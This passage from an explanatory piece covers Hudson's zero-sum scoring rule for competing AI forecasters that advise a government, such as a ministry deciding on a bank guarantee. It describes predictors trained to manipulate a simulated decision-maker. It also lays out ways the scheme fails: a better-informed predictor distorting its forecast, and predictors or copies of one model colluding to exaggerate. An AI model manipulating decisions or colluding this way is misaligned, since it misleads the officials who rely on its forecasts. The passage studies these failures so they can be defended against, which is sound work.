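Hudson combines this score with an "optimistic" decision rule. For each policy, the government believes whichever forecast it likes better, then chooses the policy that looks best. In the example of the expensive guarantee, suppose both predictors honestly report the 2% risk with a guarantee.

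| Forecasts without a guarantee | Ministry's choice | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20% (honest) | No guarantee | 0 | 0 |
| Both 40% (false) | Guarantee | 0 | 0 |
| First 20%, second 40% | No guarantee | +0.04 | −0.04 |

If both predictors exaggerate, either can gain by switching to the honest forecast, because the ministry will believe the lower risk estimate and reject the guarantee. A predictor that made a bad policy look too good would also lose, because the ministry would choose that policy and an honest rival would score better.

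Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts, the government takes its best option and all the predictors are honest about that option. Another theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum. A ministry therefore can't get the same protection just by hiring several forecasters and paying each for its own accuracy.

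The predictors may still be wrong about rejected policies, because those forecasts are usually not scored. Very large errors are risky for a predictor, since a rival might be able to get the rejected policy chosen and gain from the mistake. Hudson also shows that a government can obtain honest forecasts for several policies by choosing randomly among only the ones it finds acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires the government to risk choosing a catastrophic policy.

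Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Without the zero-sum score, the predictors became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their forecasts for all actions together improved at first and then became much worse. The decision-maker's results stopped improving sooner and at a lower level. With the zero-sum score, both the forecasts and the results kept improving.

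In the experiment with predictors that had already learned to manipulate, competition between two different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results show that the method can work in training, but the experiments used a tiny world, and the predictors were not language models advising people.

### When the competition can fail

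Hudson's theorems assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities. If one predictor has better information than the other, it may favor the policy on which its advantage is greatest. Suppose a bank's risk of a run is 50% without a guarantee and 2% with one, so the ministry should issue its expensive guarantee. One predictor estimates both risks correctly, but its rival's honest estimate of the risk without a guarantee is 80%.

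If the better-informed predictor is honest, the ministry issues the guarantee and both predictors score zero. If it reports a 31% risk without a guarantee, the guarantee seems to cut the risk by only 29 points, so the ministry rejects it and leaves a bank with a 50% risk unprotected. The predictor's forecast is 19 points too low, but its rival's is 30 points too high, so the predictor gains about 0.054.

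Hudson lists differences in information between predictors as a subject for further theoretical work. In the experiments, the two predictions differed because the training randomly switched off parts of the network, and this did not lead to dishonesty. These differences are much milder than the advantage a forecaster would get from seeing secret intelligence. A ministry should therefore give competing predictors the same information.

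The predictors must also act independently. Their scores add up to zero, so they cannot both gain points by colluding. But if both exaggerate, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest, so neither loses points as long as both keep to the agreement. Two predictors that shared another goal, such as making a government spend more on defence, could therefore agree to exaggerate. Two copies of one model might both exaggerate without communicating if each expected the other to give the same answer.

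Finally, the forecasts must affect events only through the choice of policy. If depositors read them, a predictor can again gain by steering the outcome away from its rival's forecast. The government should therefore keep competing forecasts secret until it has chosen a policy, and preferably until the outcome is known.

The policies must also be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy lunch at one of them, which might lead the professor to order something cheap and enjoy it less. A policy such as "impose sanctions" leaves a government similar freedom in how to carry it out. More detail creates many more options, but the government can search them by repeatedly comparing one half with the other. Finding the best of 1,024 options this way takes only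 ten comparisons.

### What a government could do now

Most governments could ask better questions without new technology. A ministry could ask for two probabilities of a run on a bank by 31 March, one if the ministry announces a full guarantee at 7 a.m. on Monday and one if it announces nothing, instead of asking "Will this bank suffer a run?" Each question should specify when the policy begins, how long it lasts and what counts as carrying it out. The dispute over the Imperial projections shows why the starting date matters.

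The ministry should store every conditional forecast before it makes a decision, along with the date, the predictor's version and the information it had. Afterwards, the ministry should record what it did, when and why. An auditor can then grade each warning by comparing the forecast for the chosen policy with what happened. Suppose the ministry issued a guarantee in 20 crises, and each time the predictor had forecast a 10% risk of a run with a guarantee. If the forecasts were right, about two runs should have followed. If the crises were also independent, the chance of six or more runs would be only about 1%.

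The ministry cannot use these records to test forecasts for rejected policies directly. It can learn something from cases where a delay, a court or a parliamentary vote prevented the policy it wanted, although these cases may differ from the rest. For minor decisions, it can sometimes choose at random between policies it considers equally good. An auditor should mark every other forecast about a rejected policy as untested rather than right or wrong.

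A ministry that plans to publish a forecast should also ask what will happen once it is published. It could ask for the risk of a run if it publishes a figure of 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%, each with and without a guarantee, and look for figures that would still be correct after publication. Two more questions about keeping the forecast secret would bring the total to ten. All ten would cost about $80 at the price Alexander paid for a single AI forecast, though nobody has shown that current systems answer such questions well.

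The ministry should obtain forecasts from several independent sources before any of them sees the others' answers. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, blamed Israel's surprise in October 1973 partly on the cabinet's dependence on one source of intelligence assessments. Shlaim recommended stating assumptions explicitly and having a trusted group regularly argue against the accepted view. The official inquiry into the war also recommended that the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, produce their own assessments.

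AI forecasters are independent when they come from different developers and use different models and methods. Independent forecasts are especially useful for policies that the government rejects, because forecasts about those policies can't be checked against outcomes. If one system estimates the risk of a run without a guarantee at 40% and four others estimate it at about 20%, the ministry can ask why they differ before it pays for the guarantee.
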